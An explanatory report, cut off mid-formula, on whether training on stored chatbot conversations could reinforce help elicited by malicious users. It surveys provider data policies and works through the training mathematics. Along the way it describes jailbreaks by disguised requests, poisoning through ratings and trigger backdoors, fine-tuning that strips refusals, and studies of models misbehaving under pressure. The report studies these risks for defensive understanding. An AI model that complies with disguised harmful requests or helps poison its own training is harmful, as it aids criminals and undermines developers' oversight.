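# Whether training on deployment interaction logs can reinforce capabilities elicited by malicious users

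## The question and the four conditions it depends on

Some companies that run AI chatbots train later models partly on stored user conversations. OpenAI, for example, says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, that it may train its models, including GPT-6 Astra, on what individuals do in products such as ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. In some conversations, the user asks for help that the provider's rules forbid, and gets it. Training on such a conversation might make the next model more willing to give that kind of help or better at giving it, or might do neither.

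Suppose a user wants help with a piece of malware. The model refuses the plain request, so the user presents it as legitimate work, and the model answers. The answer works, and the user clicks the thumbs-up button. The provider's monitoring doesn't flag the conversation. Some months later, the provider assembles the training data for its next model, and that data includes the conversation and its thumbs-up.

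An *interaction log* is the stored record of a session like this. It can include the prompts and answers, any tool use by the model, the ratings, and what the user did next. A *misuse episode* is a logged session in which a user sought help that the provider's rules forbid. The episode is successful if the model gave that help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that attacks designed to draw out harmful answers have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes get such answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

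### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. At that stage it makes a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of prompting such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with Florida's governor, followed by John McCain and assorted almanac entries. A model that has had further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. This further training is called *post-training*, and it usually has several parts.

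In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers, which can come from people or existing models, and train the model to produce similar text. This stage teaches the model to respond to a question instead of continuing it. The model learns purely by imitating these answers, without any examples of what to avoid.

Preference data shows which of two answers someone preferred, or whether they gave a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. Paid raters produce much of it, but ordinary users can also produce it by clicking the feedback buttons.

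People can't rate every answer a model writes in training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings. It gives each answer a numerical score for quality. Lambert calls the result a proxy at best. If the raters liked something they should not have, the reward model will tend to score similar new answers highly too.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a rating (a number or label called a *reward signal*), and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The reward model's scores are one source of this signal. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users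 like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to these signals, which is one way the click in the invented case could affect training.

All of these methods change the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines what it writes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that training adjusts these numbers slightly and that the model keeps no copies of its training data. This is a little oversimplified, since OpenAI also removes duplicates to reduce the risk that a model will repeat what it trained on, but it is the right way to think about a single conversation. One logged session, along with a great many others, slightly changes some of the weights, and is not stored in the next model for someone to retrieve.

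### Capability, willingness and elicitation

To "reinforce a capability" can mean to make a model more able to do something or more willing to do it, and the two are often confused. A model's *capability* is what it can do when it tries, even if it doesn't do so by default. Its *willingness* is how likely it is to do what a user asks rather than refuse.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a working definition of the first. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the ability themselves. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. This definition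 makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might still elicit it. It also excludes abilities that prompting can't elicit but a little more training would, and the question here has to cover those.

Willingness is a propensity, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic tendency in a model's behaviour. The paper notes that more capability never makes a model worse at a task, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can. In its example, a reckless model and a paralysed one both choose badly among gambles. The same seems true of willingness to help. A model that refuses too little assists criminals, and one that refuses too much is useless to a nurse asking about overdoses, so a provider cannot simply make a model less willing.

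*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use tools they shouldn't, found that how capable a model is has little to do with how safely it tends to behave. This tendency also depends on circumstances. Some models that looked safe in standard tests, where OpenAI's o3 misbehaved 2.2% of the time, misbehaved far more often under pressure, at rates as high as 59.3%.

Training can make a model much more willing to comply with unsafe requests without making it measurably more capable. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the company's gpt-oss model extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general capability tests held steady.

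A product's refusals can also differ from its model's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two share identical weights. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. Retraining the model on logs would change the weights but not a separate filter.

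*Elicitation* is getting a model to show an ability or behaviour that it does not show by default. It can be done with a prompt, like the disguised request in the invented case, and is called jailbreaking when the aim is to get past a safeguard. It can also be done by training. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the models without the password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred. The researchers had put these password locks in themselves, and an ordinary refusal may not behave the same way. Still, training on the log of a jailbreak might make what one user elicited in one conversation available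 to everyone.

People who build models disagree about how much of post-training is elicitation in this sense. Lambert describes an "elicitation theory", the idea that post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. But he thinks the theory is likely to hold only for lighter post-training, and not for leading models, whose post-training now uses far more computing power. Whether training on misuse logs could teach a model something new, or only make its existing capabilities easier to elicit, depends partly on how heavy the post-training is.

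### Two kinds of malicious user

Most people who misuse a chatbot presumably want the output, such as a convincing phishing email or a program that steals passwords, and any effect they have on the next model is unintended. They have no particular reason to rate responses. If they think about the log at all, they probably see it as evidence, which gives them a reason to turn training off or use a mode such as ChatGPT's Temporary Chat.

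Other users may want to change the model itself. *Poisoning* is deliberately supplying training data to change how the trained model behaves. A poisoner uses the model's answers only as a means to that end. They leave training on their conversations switched on, rate answers carefully, and may do this from many accounts. Their goal might be a model that refuses less often for everybody, or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger.

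A single log from a malicious user who only wants output may look the same as one from a poisoner trying to change the model, since logs record what users typed and clicked but not why. Across many logs, the first group's requests vary with what each user needs, and their ratings are haphazard or missing, whereas a poisoner's interactions follow a plan. Evidence that a determined poisoner can shift a model is therefore weak evidence that ordinary misuse does so by accident.

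### Keeping a log is not training on it

A provider can store a conversation or let staff read it without affecting the weights of its next model. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* states that users of personal ChatGPT plans can keep their chat history while turning off training on new conversations. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists support requests and legal matters among the reasons staff may open stored chats.

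A chatbot with a memory feature saves notes about a user and adds them to the model's context in later conversations, without changing the model's weights. If the notes make the model more pliable, they do so only for that user's account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* treats history, memory and training as separate matters and states that Temporary Chats are excluded from all three.

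Evaluation is harder to separate from training. Before deciding whether to launch a model, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. The ratings help OpenAI choose between finished models but do not change the models themselves. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it. A company that always picked the better-liked candidate could drift towards permissive models without training on any logs, but that would be a selection problem and would need a different remedy.

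Some training on misuse logs is meant to counter misuse, because a detector that learns from jailbreaks gets better at spotting them. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. A *flagged conversation* is one that a provider's detection system or staff marked as a possible breach of those rules.

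### The four conditions

For the thumbs-up in the invented case to matter to the next model's users, four things have to be true:

1. Successful misuse episodes are in the pool of data that the company trains on.
2. They receive a positive signal, so that training makes answers like these more likely.
3. The update carries over to prompts other than the ones in the logs.
4. Screening does not remove enough of the episodes to prevent this.

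All four conditions must hold, so a provider needs to prevent only one, as long as it does so thoroughly. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Even when all four hold, it is unclear whether the model has become more willing, more capable or both.

Training on interaction logs can reinforce capabilities elicited by malicious users only if logs of successful misuse enter the training pool. These users may opt out, or they may work through business accounts or the API (the interface through which other software calls a model), neither of which OpenAI trains on by default. A transcript posted on a public forum could still reach the next model through a web crawl, but that could happen even if the company never trained on its logs.

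If the same episodes are in the pool with a negative signal, training instead teaches the model to refuse requests like these. When developers choose a conversation as an example for supervised fine-tuning, that choice is itself a positive signal, even if no one rated the conversation, because the model learns to imitate the examples it is given.

If an update did not generalize, the model would answer one odd prompt and refuse everything else as before. Anyone who used the same disguise would get help, but that would be a minor problem, about as serious as one unfixed jailbreak. An update that did generalize could extend only to other wordings of the same request, to other requests on the same subject, or to forbidden requests in general.

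Screening happens before the update, but it comes last in the list because how much it has to remove depends on the other three conditions. It prevents reinforcement if too little gets through to change the model, so it does not have to be perfect. A crude filter might do if it takes many thousands of episodes to shift the model, but a filter that misses one in a hundred may not be good enough if a handful can.

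## Which conversations companies say they train on

The type of account, personal or business, mostly determines whether the malware conversation in the invented case can reach the next model's training data. Other large providers separate the two in roughly the same way as OpenAI, but they differ in how users can keep their conversations out of training and in what happens when someone rates a conversation or a safety system flags it.

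### Personal accounts in, business accounts out

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers, all at Stanford, read 28 policies, help pages and notices, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded by hand what each one disclosed about chat data. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. This conclusion is least certain for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window of its assistant, Nova. The study did not cover xAI, the maker of Grok.

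Privacy policies mostly set out what companies are permitted to do. Companies write that they "may" train on chats, and King and colleagues infer that a company does so unless it rules this out. From the policies alone, that inference is a bit of a stretch, because a company can reserve a right and never use it. It is much safer for OpenAI and Anthropic because of disclosures they have since made under EU law, described below.

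Some of the rules have changed since the Stanford review. The table shows the current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, along with those in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which covers the coding assistant Copilot. The entry on business customers of Google's office software, Workspace, comes from Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. Meta's row is older because it comes from the Stanford review.

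| Provider and product | Personal accounts | How a user keeps conversations out | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT and Codex | Eligible by default | Opt out, or use Temporary Chat | Excluded unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic: Claude and Claude Code | Eligible unless the user turns training off | Turn training off, use an incognito chat, or delete the conversation | Excluded by default |
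| Google: Gemini | Eligible while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turn the setting off, or use a temporary chat | Workspace data excluded from models outside Workspace, unless the customer permits it |
| King and colleagues on Meta AI | Eligible by default in 2025 | No clear route in 2025 | Not part of the comparison |
| GitHub: Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ eligible since 24 April 2026 | Opt out | Business and Enterprise excluded |

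Anthropic adopted this arrangement only in the autumn of 2025. Before then, it trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in or reported them, with an exception for flagged conversations. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. New users would pick a setting when they signed up, and existing users had to pick one by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025) classed the change as a switch from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a note for the Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online services' terms. Both descriptions are fair, since users are asked to choose and the policy lets Anthropic train on the conversations of anyone who doesn't say no.

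The same update extended how long Anthropic keeps conversations from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. A misuse episode from December 2026 could therefore be used to train a model in 2031. Anthropic might be much better at recognising misuse by then, but it might not check old conversations for it. If the user deletes the conversation, Anthropic leaves it out of future training. Google normally deletes Gemini activity after 18 months, but it keeps chats that human reviewers have looked at for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

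Opting out mostly affects future conversations. OpenAI says that it won't train on new conversations after a user opts out, which leaves open whether it trains on earlier ones. Google says that it processes chats into anonymised data to improve its services regardless of the Keep Activity setting. It also says that while the setting is off, it doesn't use chats to improve its AI models unless the user sends feedback. It doesn't explain how the two statements fit together.

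Coding tools matter here because a coding session can contain an entire piece of malware, along with the errors and corrections that led to a working version. Codex has a separate switch for training on what OpenAI calls "full environments", so a user who has opted out in ChatGPT still needs to check that one. Claude Code, when used through a personal plan, follows the user's Claude setting. GitHub's data from Copilot includes prompts, outputs, code snippets and the surrounding context. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds filenames, repository structure and feedback to that list, and reports that GitHub can share the data with Microsoft, its owner. According to GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, tests with data from Microsoft employees had already led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions, which gives GitHub and other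 providers a good commercial reason to want the logs.

### What a rating releases

A user who has opted out of training can unintentionally opt a conversation back in by giving feedback. OpenAI states on a help page that if such a user gives feedback, for instance by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, it may train on the entire conversation. In the invented case, the thumbs-up therefore marks the malware answer as good and also makes the conversation eligible for training, whatever the account's settings. The 13 March 2026 version of the help page lacked this paragraph, though OpenAI may have changed its explanation without changing its practice.

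Google's exception is broader in one respect. If someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback about an answer, Google collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps, to help it understand the feedback. Google may also use this data to develop its machine-learning technologies, and gives detecting and avoiding unsafe requests as one example. So if someone rates an answer to a harmless recipe question, Google could also collect their conversation about passwords from that morning.

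Anthropic's rating exception also applies to business customers. The company says on its commercial accounts page that it doesn't train on data from these accounts by default but may do so when someone gives feedback through the thumbs buttons, and that it keeps the entire related conversation for up to five years. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the buttons off. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, feedback sharing for the API is off by default, and an owner has to enable it before members of the organisation see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Clicking the button lets the user share the conversation up to that point.

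These exceptions probably bring in few misuse episodes, since most people who misuse a model have little reason to rate its responses. But the episodes they do bring in include the user's rating. If a user clicks thumbs down on a refusal, OpenAI's rule also lets the company train on that conversation, with the model's correct behaviour marked as a fault.

### What Anthropic may do with flagged conversations

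Flagged conversations probably contain more misuse than any others. Anthropic can still access them when a user has turned training off, but its documents differ on what it may do with them.

The narrowest account is in the Privacy Center, Anthropic's help pages on data, where Anthropic limits itself to enforcing its rules and detecting breaches of them, which includes training the Safeguards team's models. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* gives the same limits.

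This wording dates from when Anthropic trained on very few chats. In its privacy policy of June 2024, Anthropic promised not to train on users' conversations, except for flagged ones, which it described in almost the same words. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported the company's position that flagged chats could improve its abuse detection systems, "though not the models themselves".

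The privacy policy has since become broader. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares the January and July 2026 versions, and both have the same passage on flagged conversations. Anthropic says it will use conversations flagged for safety review "for model improvement" even if the user opts out, and it gives three purposes: detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing AI safety research. These purposes could limit what Anthropic does with the conversations, or just describe why it reviews them. The old exception did not include safety research, and the new one drops the phrase about models for the Safeguards team. ConductAtlas's summary of the September 2026 version still includes an exception for flagged content.

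Two other documents refer to training more directly. The consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, use the phrase "for model training" and give much the same three purposes. Anthropic's policy for people who don't have accounts lists the sources from which it may obtain personal data "in order to train our models", including conversations flagged for violating its rules, public web pages and purchased datasets. Anthropic adds that it may use personal information from any of these sources at each stage of training, from pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, to building safety tools.

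All of this allows Anthropic to train a classifier that spots jailbreaks, but only the broader wording allows it to train Claude itself on flagged conversations. Having permission doesn't mean the company has done so. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the user data that went into that model, does not mention flagged conversations. If Anthropic does use them for Claude, the obvious use would be to teach it to refuse, since the conversations are already marked as suspect. But the documents don't state this, and outsiders cannot check it.

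Google also uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers, even if the user turns Keep Activity off. One example it gives of protecting people from harm is updating "safety classifiers and model filters", which is closer to Anthropic's older wording than to its newer wording.

Unflagged misuse may well be a bigger concern for reinforcement than flagged conversations. Whether it can be used for training depends only on the user's ordinary privacy setting, and in the logs it looks like a conversation with a satisfied customer.

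### What the EU summaries disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of each model's training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must use the Commission's template, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the template's section on user data, providers answer yes or no to whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it, and whether they trained it on data from users' interactions with their other services or products. Because both questions are about what the provider did, a "yes" is stronger evidence than a privacy policy saying that the company may train on user data.

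For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered "no" on whether it trained on interactions with the model and "yes" on whether it trained on data from its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex as examples. Both answers can be true, even though people use ChatGPT to talk to OpenAI's models, because the ChatGPT conversations in the training data were probably with earlier models. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection, and it put the model on the EU market on 3 September, the day after it completed the summary. OpenAI doesn't explain the two answers.

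OpenAI's "no" therefore offers little reassurance. Someone who jailbroke an older model in the spring could in principle have affected GPT-6 Astra in the summer, and the answer would still be correct. If OpenAI later trains a new version of GPT-6 Astra on conversations with the current one, it will presumably have to change its answer. When a provider trains a model further on data that calls for an updated summary, the Commission wants the update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

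Anthropic answered "yes" to both questions for Claude Opus 5, although it too dated its summary 23 July 2026, the day the model entered the EU market. It says it may train on chats and coding sessions if users report feedback or bugs, or otherwise choose to allow it. It may also include data from its employees' use of internal versions of its models, which might be why it answered "yes" about the model itself, or it may have taken "the AI model" to mean Claude in general. Either way, the different answers don't show that Anthropic trains on user data more than OpenAI does.

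Both companies disclose too little to tell how much misuse entered their training data. In its template, the Commission asks for the kinds of user data, such as text or images, and a description of the services they came from. OpenAI lists text, images, video and audio, while Anthropic lists only text. Neither gives the number of conversations or their share of the training data, says at which stage of training it used them, or separates rated conversations from the rest. The Commission asks for much more about web scraping, including a list of the top 10% of scraped domains. It designed the template largely for copyright holders, not for people concerned about jailbreaks, and it wanted to protect trade secrets. The template includes a section on removing illegal content, but a lot of the help that providers forbid is legal to write down.

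California has a similar law, the Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect in 2026. King and colleagues expected little from it because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives as little detail as they expected. In five short paragraphs, the company says that it develops its systems partly with information that users provide or generate, that some of its data may include personal information, and that it began collecting data in about 2018. The summary covers all of OpenAI's systems together and doesn't identify which products the user data came from. It adds almost nothing about user conversations to what the EU summary discloses.

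### How much misuse the pool holds

The disclosures give no figure, but two public collections of conversations offer a starting point for an estimate, although the models in them are now obsolete. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models from a free website. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations. WildChat, a 2024 collection by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, came from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the researchers publish their chats. At least one of two automatic detectors marked about 10% of the users' messages and between 6% and 7% of the chatbot's as toxic.

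These percentages are a poor measure of misuse in a modern training pool. The detectors covered categories such as sexual content, harassment and violence, and most of what they flagged was sexual content. Much of that would break somebody's rules, but it is very different from malware. A polite request for a password stealer might not have triggered either detector. The sites also offered free and more or less anonymous access, which probably attracted people who wanted to test the limits. For sexual and abusive material, a few per cent is perhaps a reasonable upper guess for an ordinary consumer product. We can learn very little from the collections about serious technical misuse, except that it was not common enough to stand out.

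Successful misuse can be a tiny fraction of the conversations a company may train on and still supply many examples. King and colleagues cite a figure of 700 million ChatGPT users in August 2025. Suppose, to use two invented numbers, that one in 10,000 of them obtained a single piece of forbidden help over a year, and that half of those had left the training setting on. OpenAI's own rules would then have allowed it to train on 35,000 successful misuse episodes, scattered through many billions of messages. Whether the small fraction or the large count matters more depends on how the company selects conversations for training and how many examples it takes to change a model's behavior.

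Companies' threat reports are of limited help because they describe the worst abuse a company found and don't measure how common such abuse is among ordinary conversations. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The case shows that serious misuse of a coding agent happens and can leave extensive logs. But Anthropic had caught this person, and the malicious conversations most likely to enter training as ordinary successes come from people who never appear in a threat report.

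### Do serious misusers stay out of the pool?

One could object that the worst misuse isn't eligible for training. Someone running a large fraud operation will want to automate it, and the natural way to do that is through the API, whose data OpenAI and Anthropic exclude from training by default. A careful criminal with a personal account can turn training off, use a temporary chat or delete the conversations. If most serious misusers do one of these things, the misuse left in the training pool will mostly come from curious teenagers, people writing abusive messages and a few unskilled hackers.

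The objection is partly right, and the conversations left in the training pool are probably milder than misuse as a whole. But the objection depends on serious misuse needing a business account, and coding agents have made this less true. Codex and Claude Code can both carry out long technical tasks on personal plans, and both providers may train on those sessions unless the user opts out. A criminal who uses a stolen account also inherits its privacy settings, which are likely to be the defaults.

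The default doesn't keep all API traffic out of training, either. OpenAI offers eligible organisations free use of its models if they share their inputs and outputs: up to a million tokens (word fragments) a day on its larger models and ten million on its smaller ones. It says the shared data will inform the training of future models. Enterprise customers, and those whose data OpenAI agrees not to keep, can't join. A small company that runs a chatbot on OpenAI's API might well accept, and its own customers would have no say in the setting. OpenAI requires the company to confirm that it has permission to share the data. This protects people's privacy but doesn't keep out misuse. If someone jailbreaks that chatbot, the conversation could end up in OpenAI's training data.

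## How a logged conversation becomes a training signal

Companies can train on any part of a logged conversation, including the request, the answer, the rating and what the user did next. If a company keeps only the request, it loses the user's opinion of the answer. Other methods pass that opinion on to the new model, either directly or through a reward model. Whether the thumbs-up in the invented malware case has any effect therefore depends on the method.

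In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt together with the conversation before it, and $y$ is an answer. A model with weights $\theta$ answers $x$ with $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Because a model writes one token at a time, this probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

### Keeping only the request

A company can take the prompt from a log, ignore the original answer and its rating, and have the model in training write new answers to be graded. The grader might be a reward model, a program that runs tests, or another language model with a list of criteria.

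This method reuses the user's request but not the user's verdict on the original answer. If the grader checks only whether a program works, a new answer containing a working password stealer will score well. The original answer doesn't affect that score, so a request that the old model refused could do as much harm here as one that it granted.

Ratings can still influence training indirectly. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Lee Robinson of the code-editor company Cursor, describes how Cursor sorts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and comments into weaknesses for later versions to fix, which help shape its tests and training tasks. If many users complained about refusals, Cursor could create tasks that count a refusal as a fault, but someone would have to decide that the complaints were justified.

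### Imitating transcripts

In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model to reproduce a chosen answer by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. A lower value means that the model finds the answer more probable. The formula has no place for a rating, so the user's verdict matters only if the company used it to choose the transcript. After that, an answer that delighted the user counts the same as one that nobody complained about.

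Imitating logs indiscriminately can make a model much worse. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the chatbot's answers in WildFeedback, a selection from the WildChat conversations. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a standard set, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.1 to 51.2. WildFeedback is an especially bad set to imitate because its makers looked for conversations containing feedback, and users were dissatisfied in more than half of them. Some of the answers also came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests. Still, a company with a good model has a strong reason to be selective about which answers it trains on, and user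 ratings are an obvious way to choose them.

Another option is to train the model to imitate what the user wrote after correcting it. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Echo* with a code-completion tool used by developers at Tencent Cloud. When the tool suggests code, their system records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks the code between them until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. The code there at that point becomes the training target, after a second language model trims it to the length of a single suggestion. Developers' acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The improvement carried over to users outside the company and kept growing as the researchers added data.

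This signal is very detailed because it shows the model what the user would have preferred. It can also teach the model something new. If a skilled malware author repairs a program that the model got wrong, training on the repaired version could teach the model the repair, whereas a thumbs-up can only make the model more likely to write something it could already write. Echo's targets are short, often a single line or function call, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a whole attack technique this way.

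### Training a reward model on users' choices

Some chatbots occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. From many such choices, a company can train a reward model by minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The user chose answer $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$. $D$ is the collection of choices, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for $y_w$ gives about 0.88. Training adjusts $\phi$ to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made.

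When users rate single answers, there is no pair to compare, so the company trains the reward model to predict whether an answer will get a positive reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. The researchers trained a reward model called P[Love] on a million examples, with the share of hearts raised to 10%. They then trained versions of Llama 3 on a mixture of P[Love] and two reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on experts' judgements.

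Users' feedback influenced the new model only through P[Love], which generalised from it. An individual heart had almost no influence, but a habit shared by many users changed how the model wrote. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that put most weight on P[Love] received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%, because users often give hearts to friendly farewells.

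P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart after being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples causing this bias with a light safety classifier, but it helped only marginally. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward model to counteract the bias.

That remedy has a gap because each reward model graded answers to its own set of prompts. The safety model's prompts were adversarial, while P[Love]'s came from real users. If one of those real prompts was a disguised malware request, the answer's reward would have depended on how likely it was to get a heart. The safety score fell in both versions trained on P[Love]. Hearts cluster in companionship and personal writing, so they probably have little effect on malware in particular. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cover more of what people do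 with a chatbot, and OpenAI trained on them in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### From a score to a change in the weights

A reward, whether it comes from a reward model or a user's click, still has to change the model. The usual way is a *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

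$J(\theta)$ is the average reward the model earns with weights $\theta$, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward for one answer. $D$ is now the collection of prompts, and $y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model being trained writes the answers itself. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make answer $y$ more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The arrow means the new weights replace the old ones, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

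Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in only two ways. It complies with probability $p$, earning a reward of 1, or refuses with probability $1-p$, earning 0. The change in $p$ during training is easiest to follow through the log-odds of complying, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can rise or fall without limit while $p$ stays between 0 and 1.

When the model complies, the push on $\ell$ is the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $\ell$, which is $1-p$. When it refuses, the reward is 0 and there is no push. Since the model complies a fraction $p$ of the time, the expected push is

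$$p \times 1 \times (1-p) + (1-p)\times 0 \times (-p) = p(1-p).$$

If the model complies 2% of the time, this comes to about 0.02. If it complies half the time, it comes to 0.25.

Suppose a user disguises a request and thereby raises the probability of compliance from 2% to 50%. Successes become 25 times as common, but each has about half the effect, because the model was already more likely to comply. The expected update reinforcing compliance is therefore about 13 times as large. It is largest when the probability is 50%, and a disguise that works 98% of the time produces as small an expected update as one that works 2% of the time. This calculation covers only the disguised prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model also becomes more likely to comply with the plain request.

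The factor of 13 depends on the training method. Many companies have the model answer each prompt several times and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This leaves the expected push in the example unchanged. Some methods then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The push becomes roughly 0.14 for the plain request and 0.5 for the disguised one, so the factor falls to 3.6. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor skips this division when training its coding model, Composer, because it would magnify trivial differences between answers that are all equally correct.

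Small groups also often miss rare successes. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks mentions groups of 16 or 128 attempts. If a model complies 2% of the time, all 16 attempts have a 72% chance of being refusals, in which case the model learns nothing from that prompt. With 128 attempts, the chance is about 8%.

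If a company instead uses imitation and fine-tunes on one selected successful transcript, the push on the log-odds is $1-p$, without the factor of $p$ that accounts for how rarely such successes happen. The push is 0.98 for the plain request and 0.5 for the disguised one. A rare success that would seldom come up in reinforcement learning can therefore have a large effect if someone selects it as a good example.

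### Optimising directly on the ratings

A company can also skip the reward model and train directly on users' choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this for pairs by minimising

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

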